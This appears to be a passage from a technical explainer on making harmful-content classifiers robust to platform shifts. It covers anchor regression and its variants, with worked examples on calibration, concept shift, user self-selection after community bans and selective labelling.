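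The probit link also changes what the penalty measures. Its score residual is y − p multiplied by a weight, which is about 1.6 when p is 0.5 and 2.7 when p is 0.01. A penalty of zero means that a weighted average of the errors is zero on each platform, so the average predicted probability can still differ somewhat from the actual share of harmful posts.

Londschien and colleagues claim no robustness guarantee for anchor boosting at any finite γ, and mention only a very preliminary result for the limit of infinite γ. They rely on intuition from the linear case and on trees predicting constant values outside the range of the training data. A tree model gives a post far more aggressive than any in training the same score as the most aggressive training posts, other features being equal. This prevents wild extrapolation, but if the risk keeps rising beyond that range, the score won't rise with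 it. Without a theorem, γ is a tuning setting with no formal connection to the size of a shift.

### A linear layer on language-model embeddings

Developers often build a classifier by using an existing language model, unchanged, to compute an embedding of each post, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text. They then train only a linear layer on the embeddings. If the label is a numerical severity grade and the loss is squared error, Theorem 1 can apply to this layer, because the theorem doesn't restrict where the features come from.

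The guarantee requires the embedding, the label and the hidden variables to follow linear equations in which each platform adds a fixed amount. Moving from a news site to a gaming chat would have to shift the embedding of a threat, a joke and a question about the weather by the same vector. If a fixed shift is the only difference between two platforms, their average embeddings may differ, but the spread around the average should be the same, which the developer can test on the training data.

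Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, prove a guarantee for nonlinear features. They assume that an unknown function φ* maps the raw data to a smaller set of numbers, and that these numbers and a real-valued label together follow a linear structural causal model with additive shifts. Their method trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and reconstructs it, to recover φ*. It then fits a linear predictor on the compressed data with DRIG, a relative of anchor regression that also handles shifts in variance and treats one environment as the reference.

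Their first result assumes that the learned representation matches φ* up to an affine map (multiplication by an invertible matrix, plus a constant). For any linear predictor on that representation, the worst-case squared error over a bounded set of shifts then equals the error in the reference environment plus γ times the weighted average of how much the training environments' errors exceed it. This sum can be computed from the training data. Like Theorem 1, the result holds for finite γ.

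Sola and colleagues' second result compares their method with all other predictors, linear or not. It also assumes that noise and shifts have elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution, and that the average shift affects the label only through the representation. Under these assumptions, no function of the raw data with finite mean square has a smaller worst-case squared error. They also simulated data that violated the elliptical assumption, and their method showed no clear loss of accuracy relative to two standard alternatives.

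Neither result covers yes-or-no labels, log loss, thresholds or an arbitrary frozen embedding. Sola and colleagues train their representation for this purpose and cite conditions under which it recovers φ* up to an affine map, such as a mixture of normal distributions for the compressed data and a piecewise linear decoder. A developer who uses a language model's embedding would need a separate argument that it also recovers φ* up to an affine map.

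For harmful-or-not labels, the developer can train a logistic layer on the embeddings and add the penalty on each platform's calibration gap. This takes little compute because the language model stays fixed. But a low penalty may be weak evidence of robustness. Embeddings usually contain a lot of information about language and style, so the layer can combine a few coordinates into an approximate platform indicator that acts as a separate intercept for each training platform. That closes all the training gaps without making the layer better at recognizing harm. On a new platform, the same coordinates could raise or lower every score by an amount unrelated to harm.

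### Equal averages, unequal miss rates

Even if the penalty keeps the average score equal to the share of harmful messages on new platforms too, the miss rate, which is the share of harmful messages that the classifier fails to flag, can still take almost any value. The table shows three platforms, each with 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. The same classifier scores every message, and the company flags those that score at least 0.5. Recall is the share of harmful messages flagged, or 100% minus the miss rate.

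| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with score 0.9 | 100 (90 harmful) | none | 100 (10 harmful) |
| Messages with score 0.1 | none | 1,000 (100 harmful) | none |
| Messages with score of about 0.011 | 900 (10 harmful) | none | 900 (90 harmful) |
| Average score | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Actual share of harmful messages | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 90% | 0% | 10% |
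| Harmless messages flagged | 1.1% | 0% | 10% |

The mean residual is zero on all three platforms, so the logistic penalty is zero for any ξ. On platforms 1 and 2 the classifier is also calibrated at every score, so the probit penalty is zero there too. These two platforms differ in how much the classifier can tell from the text. Users of platform 2 might write in a language the model can't read, or in code.

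Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. Any threshold above 0.1 catches nothing on platform 2, while a threshold of 0.1 or lower flags all 1,000 messages there. On platform 1, a threshold of 0.1 still catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 1.1% of harmless ones.

The log-loss part of the criterion does differ across the platforms, averaging 0.09, 0.33 and 0.62. If all three were in the training data, training would favor a model that separated the messages better. But log loss on the training platforms does not bound log loss on a new one, and Proposition 1 covers only the mean residual.

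If a classifier is calibrated at every score, a company can estimate recall without labels by dividing the sum of the flagged messages' scores by the sum of all scores. This estimate is correct on platform 1 (90%) and platform 2 (0%), but on platform 3 it is 90% when the true recall is 10%. Platform 3 has the same scores as platform 1, but most of its harmful messages have low scores. A company can't tell from a mean residual of zero which of these situations it is in.

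A company cannot rely on an anchor penalty to promise a customer or regulator that its classifier will miss no more than 10% of harmful messages on any new platform, even if Proposition 1 holds exactly. The miss rate depends only on the scores of the harmful messages, and finding those messages on a new platform requires labeling a sample that includes messages the classifier did not flag. If the mean residual stays at zero, the company can still estimate how much harmful content there is, which helps it decide how many reviewers to hire.

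## Which new platforms the guarantee covers

A new platform falls inside the robustness set of Theorem 1 if it meets three conditions. First, it must differ from the training data in a direction in which the training platforms already differ from each other. Second, the difference in that direction must be at most √γ times the typical difference in training. Third, the difference must come from adding something to the features, the label or the hidden variables without changing the relations between them. These conditions assume that the anchor is exogenous, but platforms often aren't.

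A company can set the size of the shifts it protects against by choosing γ, but it can choose their directions only by collecting data from more platforms. No value of γ helps where a word means something different.

### Five platforms show at most four directions

Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that increasing γ enlarges the robustness set only within the span of the shift matrix M. With k training platforms, that span has at most k − 1 dimensions. Each platform has one vector of averages, and after centering, the weighted sum of these vectors is zero, so the last one follows from the others. Two platforms therefore span at most a line, and three span at most a plane.

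Embeddings from smaller language models often have 768 coordinates. With five training platforms, the robustness set contains no shift in at least 764 independent directions. If a sixth platform differed from the first five in a purely random direction, only about 0.5% of the squared length of its shift (4/768) would lie in the span on average. A real sixth platform probably shares much of its shift with the first five, because message length, formality and profanity vary across almost all platforms. But any part it doesn't share, such as a new subject or a new language, puts it outside the set.

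A shift outside the set can be harmless. In the proof of Theorem 1, a shift v affects the error only through wᵀv, which can be zero. If the new platform has more posts about gardening and the classifier gives that direction no weight, the error doesn't change. A shift can do harm when it is in a direction that the classifier relies on and in which the training platforms never shifted. The anchor penalty doesn't discourage this reliance, because weights in those directions don't change the mean residual of any training platform.

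The directions of shift include the label as well as the features. In an earlier example, the platform with more aggressive wording also had stricter reviewers. Strictness shifted half as far as wording, and the slope for large γ was 1.5. Suppose a new platform's wording shifts by 3 but its reviewers have average strictness. The model then grades its posts 1.5 points too high on average. An engineer looking only at the features would see a shift along the same line as in training, but the combined shift in wording and strictness is in a new direction.

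Recording more anchors can reveal more directions. With five platforms and four languages as separate anchors, the limit rises from four to seven. Treating each combination of platform and language as its own environment raises it to 19, but the company then needs labeled posts from all 20 combinations. The averages for combinations with few posts will be noisy.

DRIG, the method that Sola and colleagues built on, also uses differences in variance, which can reveal still more. Its main condition, set out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026), is that every other environment must vary at least as much as the reference environment in every direction. Two platforms could be enough to cover all 768 directions if one varied more than the other in each. But one platform rarely varies more than another in every direction. Comments on a news site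 may vary more in length than messages in a gaming chat but less in slang, in which case neither can be the reference.

### What training data can't say about a new direction

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang study new directions in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. They use a linear model in which platforms shift only the features:

X = v + η
Y = β*ᵀX + ξ

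Here v is the platform's shift, η is the variation of the features within a platform, and ξ is the part of the label that the features don't cause. A hidden variable such as intent can make η and ξ correlated.

If a training platform shifts the features by v, its average label moves by β*ᵀv, so comparing platforms reveals β* only along the training shifts. In any other direction, the data show a mixture of the feature's own effect and its correlation with intent, and many ways of separating the two fit equally well. Each implies a different error on a platform that shifts in that direction. The worst-case error is then only partially identified, meaning that the training data narrow it to a set of possible values instead of one.

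This set is unbounded unless one limits how large the effects can be, so Kostin and colleagues assume that the length of β* is at most C. After subtracting the part of β* that the training data reveal, written β^S, they obtain C_ker = √(C² − ‖β^S‖²), the largest possible effect in the unseen directions. For a predictor with weights b, the worst error over all models that fit the training data is

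γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)² + γ(β^S − b)ᵀM_seen(β^S − b) + error on unshifted data

The columns of R are the new directions, and γ′ limits the squared size of the shift along them. The middle term covers shifts in familiar directions, and M_seen describes their shape. The first term depends on C, which the user has to guess.

Suppose the number of emoji, scaled to variance 1, hardly differs between the training platforms but might differ on the next one. Suppose also that it is uncorrelated with the other features, that least squares gives it a weight of 0.5, and that its true effect could be anything from −1 to 1. With weight b, a shift of size t can add as much as t²(1 + |b|)² to the error, because the true effect could have size 1 and the opposite sign to b. For t = 2, this is 9 with a weight of 0.5 and 4 with a weight of 0. Dropping the emoji count adds only 0.25 to the error on familiar data.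 The weight that minimizes the worst-case error is 0 once t² reaches 0.5. For smaller shifts it is between 0 and 0.5, for example 0.25 when t² = 0.2.

The general result has the same form. Once γ′ exceeds a certain threshold, the best predictor gives the new directions no weight, which Kostin and colleagues call abstaining. Its worst-case error is γ′C_ker² plus a term that doesn't depend on γ′. Because γ′ measures squared size, doubling the length of a shift quadruples the first term. In familiar directions, the best achievable error levels off as the shifts grow.

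Full abstention would severely limit a text classifier. To protect against large shifts in every direction that its five platforms don't reveal, a company would have to discard at least 764 of 768 directions and recognize harm from the four or fewer that remain. In practice, it has to decide which new directions to worry about, and the training data don't help with that decision.

Neither anchor regression nor least squares abstains. Kostin and colleagues simulated seven environments with 15 features, which revealed six directions of shift, and then added shifts in two new directions. As γ′ increased, the worst-case errors of both methods grew much faster than that of the predictor designed for new directions.

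### The gene-expression experiment

Kostin and colleagues also used real measurements of gene activity in single cells from an experiment in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time. The dataset covers 162,751 cells and 622 genes. They selected 28 genes that are always active in untreated cells and predicted each one from the three genes most strongly correlated with it.

Each training set contained 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells in which the biologists had suppressed one of the three predictor genes, so it revealed one direction of shift. There were 84 training sets, one for each combination of the 28 targets and three predictor genes. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from interventions on the other two predictor genes, and the rest came from the same intervention as in training. Kostin and colleagues also varied the strength of the shift by choosing test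 cells closer to or further from the average untreated cell. They set γ to 50 for both anchor regression and DRIG.

When all the test cells came from the familiar intervention, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. When a third of the cells came from unfamiliar interventions, both had higher errors than least squares. As the unfamiliar share grew, the gap widened between their errors and those of the predictor designed for new directions, whose error stayed fairly stable even under strong shifts. The paper plots the errors as averaged curves on a scale from 0.1 to 0.5, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

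The experiment used only three features and one value of γ, so it is far from text classification, but its result matters for a company with few platforms. Once a third of the test data shifted in new directions, least squares, with no protection against shifts, did better than anchor regression, which protected against the wrong ones.

The γ used, 50, was also small. If every cell counts equally, it covers only about 31% of the distance to the mean of the 20 treated cells, because those cells contribute so little to the average squared shift. Covering the full distance would take a γ of about 535.

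### One rare platform can force a large γ

The figure of 535 follows from a rule. If one platform supplies a share w of the data and is the only one to shift in some direction, γ must be at least (1 − w)/w for the robustness set to include that shift. This minimum is 9 for a platform with 10% of the posts and 99 for one with 1%. Giving each of k platforms equal weight, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise when sizes are very uneven, makes the share 1/k. With ten platforms, the minimum is then 9, however few posts the shifted platform has.

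At γ = 99, the predictor guards against shifts about ten times the typical size along every direction in the training data, but it is less accurate on ordinary platforms.

Londschien proposes CVaR anchor regression as a remedy. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes instead of all outcomes. The new criterion is

Σ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ CVaR_α(μₑ(b)²)

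The first term is still the average variance of the residuals within platforms. The second term averages the squared mean residuals over only the worst fraction α of the data. At α = 1 this is ordinary anchor regression. At α = 0.1, the second term includes only the platforms with the largest mean residuals, up to a tenth of the data.

Londschien proves an equality like Theorem 1 for this criterion, under the same linear model but with a different robustness set. In ordinary anchor regression, the set is an ellipsoid whose proportions come from the average squared shift. The new set is a union of ellipsoids, one for every reweighting of the training data that increases no part's weight by more than a factor of 1/α. It contains the anchor regression set for γ and lies within the one for γ/α.

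If α is no larger than the share of the smallest platform, the set is the convex hull of the training shifts and their mirror images, scaled by √γ. The convex hull consists of all weighted averages of these points. With γ = 1, the set includes every training platform, however rare, and every blend of them. It still lies in the same span, so five platforms still give at most four independent directions.

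### A worked example with unequal noise

In the example where 90% of the data shift by 1 and the other 10% shift by 3 in another direction, anchor regression with γ = 10 protects against shifts within a disc of radius 3. Covering the rare shifts takes γ = 1/w = 10 instead of 9 because each kind of shift is positive as often as negative. CVaR anchor regression with γ = 1 and α = 0.1 protects against shifts within a diamond that reaches 1 in the common direction and 3 in the rare one. Both regions include all the training shifts, but the disc has nearly five times the area.

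In Londschien's full example, two hidden variables each raise one feature, and the label is their sum plus noise. The label noise has variance 2 on the common platforms and 1 on the rare ones. In moderation, this could mean reviewers disagree more on the common platforms. The table gives the expected squared errors.

| Method | Common platforms | Rare platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
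| GroupDRO | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

CVaR anchor regression has lower errors than anchor regression on both the common and the rare platforms. It keeps a weight of 0.41 on the feature that shifts by only 1 and reduces the weight on the other feature to 0.14, while anchor regression reduces both weights to 0.09. Compared with least squares, it loses some accuracy on the common platforms and gains more on the rare ones.

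GroupDRO, a widely used method for training on several groups, minimizes the largest error of any group. Here its error is 3.21 on both the common and the rare platforms. Label noise that no predictor could remove accounts for 2 of that error on the common platforms and 1 on the rare ones. Above that minimum, GroupDRO's error is 1.21 on the common platforms and 2.21 on the rare ones, so the result is less fair than the equal totals suggest. The corresponding error for CVaR anchor regression is 1.45 on both.

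GroupDRO gives extra weight to the platform with the largest total error. Londschien objects that a platform's error can be largest merely because its data are noisy, in which case the extra weight makes the estimates less precise without making the predictor more robust. A safety team that trained with GroupDRO could therefore optimize for the platform whose reviewers agree least. CVaR anchor regression avoids this by reweighting only the squared mean residuals. If the noise is the same on every platform, GroupDRO and CVaR anchor regression with γ = 1 and a small enough α give the same predictor.

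The method has two drawbacks. If the training shifts form an ellipsoid, it gives the same predictor as anchor regression with a larger γ, but with less precise estimates. Chance errors in the mean residuals of small platforms also do more harm, because the criterion picks out the largest residuals. In simulations of three examples, smaller values of α consistently reduced the error with at least 1,000 observations.

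### The New York taxi data

Londschien also tried the method on New York taxi trips. The model predicted the logarithm of the total charge from distance, duration, time of day, payment type and similar features. The anchor was the pickup zone, which gave 261 environments. The training data were about 6.03 million trips from July 2019, and the test data were 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, during the pandemic.

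He fitted linear models, boosted trees and neural networks with different combinations of γ and α. For all three, lowering both together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of the data, ranked by zone, while the average over all zones stayed about the same. The paper shows these results as curves.

This is encouraging evidence that the shape of the robustness set matters in practice, even for boosted trees and neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. But the taxi data are an easy case for the condition on directions. With 261 zones and at most a few dozen features, shifts across zones can cover every direction, while a company with five platforms and 768 features would see shifts in very few. The test also used later data from the same city, and testing on a new city would be closer to launching on a new platform.

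### When a word means something else

Concept shift often changes a coefficient, but Theorem 1 assumes the coefficients stay fixed. When one changes, anchor regression can fail without any sign of it in the penalty.

Suppose the severity grade follows

Y = sX + noise

where X is 1 if a post contains a particular slur and −1 if it doesn't. Half the posts in the sample contain it on every platform, so X averages zero. On platforms that supply 90% of the data, the slur signals abuse and s = 1. The other 10% comes from a community that has reclaimed the word. Posts containing it there are mostly friendly, and s = −1.

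X and Y both average zero on every platform, so the residual Y − bX also averages zero for any coefficient b. The anchor penalty is therefore always zero, and γ has no effect. α has no effect either, because there are no large mean residuals. Every setting of γ and α gives the least-squares coefficient, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

In the community that reclaimed the word, the correct coefficient is −1, so the fitted model's excess squared error (the error beyond the noise) is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24. A model that ignored the word would have an excess error of 1 there. On the other platforms, the fitted model's excess error is 0.04, which brings its average down to 0.36, compared with 1 for ignoring the word. A team that checked only the overall error and the anchor penalty would see an accurate model with a penalty of zero, even though the model would grade the community's friendly posts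 1.8 points too high.

If the communities use the word at different rates, γ does have an effect, but it can be the wrong one. Suppose X now measures how heavily a post uses the word compared with the overall average, with a mean of 0.9 in the community that reclaimed the word, a mean of −0.1 elsewhere, and variance 1 within each group. The community that uses the word more now has lower average severity. Anchor regression can close that gap only by lowering the coefficient, which falls from 0.67 at γ = 1 to 0.30 at γ = 5, turns negative at about γ = 11, and approaches −0.8 as γ grows. In that limit, the mean residuals vanish in both groups, but the model treats the slur as a sign of harmlessness everywhere, so the excess error of 3.24 moves to the 90% of the data where the slur is abusive.

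### Different rules and different reviewers

A difference in content rules or reviewers may or may not be additive. The table gives four examples with numerical severity grades.

| Difference on the new platform | Effect on the grade | Additive? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers are stricter about everything | 0.5 higher for every post | Yes |
| Reviewers avoid the ends of the scale | Every grade moves halfway toward the average | No |
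| A rule bans gambling links | 3 higher for posts with such a link | No |
| Users have reclaimed a slur | The slur's coefficient changes sign | No |

Theorem 1 allows for the shift caused by reviewers being stricter overall. But reviewers who avoid the ends of the scale halve every coefficient, which can leave the average grade unchanged.

The gambling rule moves the average grade only slightly. If 2% of posts contain gambling links, the average rises by 0.06, which adds 0.0036 to the squared mean residual. A model trained under the old rule is wrong by 3 points on each of those posts, which adds 0.18 to the mean squared error, or 50 times as much. The anchor penalty captures a smaller part of a rule's effect when the rule applies to fewer posts, and many content rules apply to only a small share of posts.

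Whether a difference requires new coefficients also depends on the features. If an embedding separates friendly uses of a slur from hostile ones, the same coefficients can work in both communities. The community that reclaimed the word has more friendly uses. A richer representation can turn some concept shift into a change in the mix of content, but not when the same text deserves different labels in different communities.

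### Methods that use more than the averages

DRIG compares squared errors instead of mean residuals, so it does respond to the reclaimed slur. In the example where X averages zero everywhere, with the majority platforms as the reference, its coefficient is 1 − 0.2γ. The coefficient drops to 0 at γ = 5, where the model ignores the word, and to −1 at γ = 10, where the model is wrong for the majority. DRIG's guarantee also assumes the same B in every environment, so the theory gives no reason to stop at γ = 5.

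Berarducci and colleagues' method uses two environments and needs no structural model, only that the squares of the features and the label have finite averages. It covers any new environment whose average squares and products stay within a bound computed from the two. Computing that bound involves finding coefficients at which the difference between the two environments' errors has zero slope. For the reclaimed slur, that difference is −4b, whose slope is −4 for every b, so no such coefficient exists.

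In such cases, Berarducci and colleagues suggest adding functions of the features, such as curves instead of straight lines. They assume that the same coefficients give the expected label in both environments. That assumption fails for a reclaimed slur unless the features distinguish the two communities.

Yang and colleagues address changes in the mix of content. They create artificial environments from a single dataset by reweighting examples according to the model's predictions, and penalize the model if its squared error varies between them. On single-cell gene data, combining this penalty with DRIG gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings. The method could help on a new forum that has many more hostile posts but applies the same standards. But reweighting leaves p(y | x) unchanged, so it offers no protection when the standards differ.

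When platforms differ in their written rules, such as a ban on gambling links, a model that takes the policy as an input has an advantage over all of these methods, because the company doesn't need training platforms with the same rule. But a community's own use of a slur may not appear in any policy, and the company may learn of it only by labeling that community's posts.

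## When the anchor is not exogenous

Theorem 1 requires an exogenous anchor, which means that data from different platforms may differ only because of how each platform affects users, posts and labels. If people choose a platform because of what they intend to post, the differences in the training data also reflect that choice.

*Causality and Distribution Shift* (Thams, 2022) gives a small numerical example about a drug and disease severity, which can also be read as a moderation problem. Intent follows a standard normal distribution, people with worse intentions are more likely to post on a lenient site, and posting there raises a post's severity by θ. Posts on the lenient site are then more severe than posts elsewhere by about θ + 0.8 on average, and the anchor penalty is computed from this difference. If a company assigned people to sites at random, the difference would be only θ.

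### What can influence each candidate anchor

A company can't tell from the training data which variables affect an anchor, so it has to work out what determines each anchor's value. The table lists seven candidate anchors.

| Candidate anchor | What may influence it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Intent, bans elsewhere | Members of a banned community join another site |
| Product | The user's task | People open a coding assistant to write code |
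| Interface language | The user's background | First language affects both the setting and the wording |
| Detected language | The text | Slang or a long quotation changes the result |
| Region | The user's background, labelling practice | Moderators label posts in some countries only |
| User cohort | Earlier posts and penalties | A cohort of "previously flagged" users |
| Date | Very little | A company labels more posts after an incident |

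The date is the strongest candidate for an exogenous anchor, because posts don't affect the calendar. Bühlmann gives blocks of consecutive observations as the standard example of environments that don't depend on the label. But the differences between past months may have little in common with those between an old platform and a new one, in which case the new platform lies outside the robustness set. The time of day is a weaker anchor than the month, because people choose when to post.

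Exogeneity rules out common causes as well as reverse causation. Region and interface language are fairly stable for any one user, and few people move to another country because of what they want to write, but a person's upbringing affects where they live, which language they choose and how they phrase an insult.

A user cohort can be nearly exogenous or clearly endogenous, depending on its definition. Sign-up month is fixed for each account, though a ban on another site may have prompted the sign-up. A cohort based on past behavior depends causally on earlier posts and on the classifier that scored them.

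The clearest exogenous anchor is one that a company assigns at random, such as which of two interface designs a user sees. It protects only against the kinds of shift that the designs produce.

### Users choose where to post

Academics who left Twitter for Bluesky are a harmless example of self-selection. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) relates what 206,898 academics had posted about on Twitter to whether they moved. After controlling for other characteristics, the topics most strongly associated with moving were Twitter itself, affirmative action and artificial intelligence. A classifier team comparing the two platforms afterwards would find differences in subject matter that existed before anyone had posted on Bluesky.

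The same happens with harmful content. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities*, followed users of two communities that Reddit banned. Members of r/The_Donald moved to their own site, and members of r/fatpeoplehate moved to Voat, a Reddit clone with few rules. The researchers scored each user's pre-ban Reddit posts with an automated toxicity model, then estimated which users went on to post on the new site.

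In both communities, users with higher toxicity scores were more likely to move to a new site. The regression coefficients were 0.78 for r/The_Donald and 1.12 for r/fatpeoplehate, with standard errors of about 0.15. For r/The_Donald, a 20% increase in toxicity was associated with an 8% increase in the probability of posting on the new site. Users who were active in fewer other communities were also more likely to move. Ties to members who had already moved made no clear difference at this step.

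These are associations, and Russo and colleagues matched accounts by exact username, so they missed anyone who took a new name. But the toxicity scores come from posts written before the ban, which supports an arrow from user to platform. People may also change platform or language to avoid enforcement, which adds an arrow from moderation decisions to both of those anchors.

The platform can also affect how hostile its users are. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) compares two banned communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, before and after they moved to new sites. Posting and the numbers of active users and newcomers fell after the moves, but users from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization. A platform's mean residual can therefore combine the hostility users bring with them and the hostility the platform adds.

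### Moderation changes who stays and what they write

One platform's bans can change another platform's user population. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) covers six Voat communities on ordinary subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures. Their average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to more than 0.24 by mid-2018 and then stayed near 0.25. Reddit banned several communities during those years, and in most periods users who had arrived since the latest ban made up 60–80% of Voat's active users. Toxicity in Reddit's r/funny stayed flat, averaging 0.127.

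A team that used "Voat" as one value of the anchor would therefore compute one mean residual across populations that differed greatly between 2015 and 2018. The difference between Voat and Reddit also depended on topic. Over the whole period, Voat's community for funny posts scored 1.8 times as high as its Reddit counterpart, while the two technology communities scored almost the same.

Tomašević and colleagues call their results descriptive. Voat's loose rules may have attracted hostile users regardless of what Reddit did, and the researchers couldn't follow individual users from one site to the other. They also measured toxicity with a classifier, which may have missed coded language specific to Voat. Safety teams have the same problem when they rely on a model's scores on a platform where users write differently.

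Moderation also affects people who stay. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) examines changes in 16,800 users' activity, toxicity and range of communities after a moderation intervention. It starts from earlier findings that users react differently to the same intervention. A uniform reaction would be an additive shift of the kind Theorem 1 allows. If some users leave, some soften their wording and others become angrier, the spread of the data changes as well as the average.

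Researchers study such feedback under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes it as a shift in the data in response to the deployment of a model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, point out that most real shifts are only partly of this kind. They write the data at time t, after deployment of a model with parameters θ, as the mixture

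D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

Here D(θ) is the data distribution that the model induces, P_t is a distribution that changes for outside reasons, and α_t is the share of P_t in the mix. (This α is unrelated to the α in CVaR anchor regression.) For a moderation team, D(θ) might describe people who have learned what gets blocked, and P_t might describe people who are discussing an election.

Theorem 1 still covers a shift that users make in response to the classifier, provided the shift stays in the robustness set and is independent of the noise. Independence is the harder condition to meet. If a classifier blocks posts with unusually aggressive wording, the people who wrote them have the most reason to change how they write, so their shift depends on the noise in X. It is also doubtful that the shift will stay in the robustness set, because a company can't tell how users will react to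 a classifier from data collected before its launch.

Many companies deal with feedback by retraining on recent data. Lee and Zrnic show that, for a loss with enough curvature, each round of retraining moves the parameters closer to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. A stable point is a model that best fits the data it induces. The response can be stronger when more of the data come from outside causes. When at least half do, the permitted response is twice as strong as when none do. But the stable point moves when P_t changes, and retraining tracks it poorly when those changes are fast. The result concerns average loss on current data, so it doesn't cover a platform that the company hasn't entered yet.

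### Labels that exist only for flagged posts

An anchor that is exogenous among all posts can stop being exogenous among the labelled ones, because moderators mostly review posts that users report or an older classifier flags. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose two platforms are identical and 10% of posts on each are abusive. The company labels a random sample on the first. On the second it labels only flagged posts, and the flagging system is as accurate as the threshold in the earlier example of two forums. Abusive posts then make up 10% of the labelled data from the first platform and 64% from the second. The difference comes entirely from the choice of posts to label. Raising γ makes the predictor robust to larger differences of this kind, but less accurate under the shifts that users will produce.

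The selection also distorts the relation between wording and abuse. On the second platform, the only harmless posts with labels are those the system flagged as abusive. A model trained on them would underestimate how strongly aggressive wording indicates abuse. The abusive posts that the system missed have no labels, so they can't contribute to the residuals.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses 1.14 billion Bluesky posts and 11.9 million moderation labels from March to December 2025, or about one label for every 96 posts. An unlabeled post isn't necessarily harmless, so besides posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the study includes the 1,000 unmoderated posts most similar in meaning to them, as likely examples of missed harm. For harmless content, it uses 1,000 posts from verified organizations, where harm should be rare.

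*BAN-PL* (2023), a Polish dataset, uses posts that moderators had banned as its harmful class and a random sample of other posts as its neutral class, which can include harmful posts that no moderator saw. Moderators had banned some posts for the vague reason "inappropriate" alone. *BAN-PL* trained a classifier on the clearer cases and kept the 85% of vague cases that the classifier scored as harmful. More than half of the harmful class (197,445 of 345,831 items) passed through this step, so its content depends on a classifier's predictions from the text as well as on moderators' decisions.

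Labelling can vary by region too. Bluesky's company runs five country-specific moderation services. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that only those for Germany, Turkey and Brazil had issued labels. Turkey's service had issued 31 labels, 25 of them for whole accounts. If region is the anchor, a mean residual based on so few labels would mostly reflect how Turkey's service picks its cases.

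User reports add a different bias. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) argues that reports by victims of child sexual abuse come only from children who are mature enough to see the value of reporting and are not under an offender's control. Labels based on these reports carry the bias into the model. If children on one platform are younger, fewer of them report, so the platform looks safer than it is.

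How much accuracy is lost depends on the method. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) includes simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff learn the outcomes only of calls they investigate. Every method that learned from outcomes lost accuracy under these selective labels. A model that predicted only the staff's decisions kept its accuracy, because those decisions are recorded for every call. The equivalent in moderation would predict which posts get flagged, which is a different target from harm. Labelling a random sample on every platform removes the problem, but when harm is rare the company has to label many posts to find a few harmful ones.

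### Anchors computed from the text

A company without reliable metadata might run a language detector over its posts, or sort them into topics, and use the result as the anchor A. The causal graph then has an arrow from X to A. The text contains the noise in X and traces of the user's intent, so A is correlated with both.

Bühlmann discusses estimating environments from data for invariant causal prediction, a method that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The method still controls false findings if the environments are estimated without any variable that the label influences. Text can meet this condition when the label is a reviewer's verdict, because the reviewer reads the text first, but not when the label stands for the writer's actual purpose, because that purpose shapes the text. Anchor regression requires more in either case, since no arrow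 in the causal graph may point into the anchor.

A text-derived anchor can also leave the predictor unchanged. This happens when A is a linear function of the features, such as a weighted sum of embedding coordinates that gives the probability that a post is in Spanish. Least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every feature, and therefore with A, so the penalty is already zero and anchor regression returns the least-squares predictor for every γ ≥ 1. A team could set γ to 100 and find no correlation between the residuals and detected language, even though the penalty had added no protection.

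Real language detectors are not exactly linear, and they assign each post to a single language. The penalty then depends on the part of the detector's output that a linear function of the features can't reproduce. Some of this is detection error, which is most common in short posts and posts that mix languages.

### An anchor driven by intent

An endogenous anchor can still improve predictions. In the following example, A measures how lenient a user's chosen site is, X how aggressive the wording is, and Y how severe a reviewer considers the post after looking at the user's history. Intent drives all three:

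- H = noise
- A = H + noise
- X = H + noise
- Y = H + noise

The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The part of X that A predicts is A/2, and the same is true of Y. Because A has variance 2, these predicted parts have variance 1/2 and covariance 1/2. What remains of X has variance 3/2, and its covariance with what remains of Y is 1/2. Anchor regression multiplies the predicted parts by γ, so the coefficient is

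b = (1/2 + γ/2)/(3/2 + γ/2) = (γ + 1)/(γ + 3)

The weight on aggressive wording is 0.5 for least squares and 0.75 for γ = 5, and it approaches 1 as γ grows. In the earlier two-platform example, where the platform affected only the wording, a larger γ reduced this weight. Here a larger γ increases it, because wording and severity differ between lenient and strict sites by the same amount.

The residual is (1 − b)H − b(noise in X) + (noise in Y). The table gives its expected square for four new populations.

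| New population | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.5 | 1.625 |
| Intent shifts by 2, and wording and severity with it | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| Only wording shifts by 2 | 2.5 | 3.875 |
| Intent and severity shift by 2, average wording stays the same | 5.5 | 5.625 |

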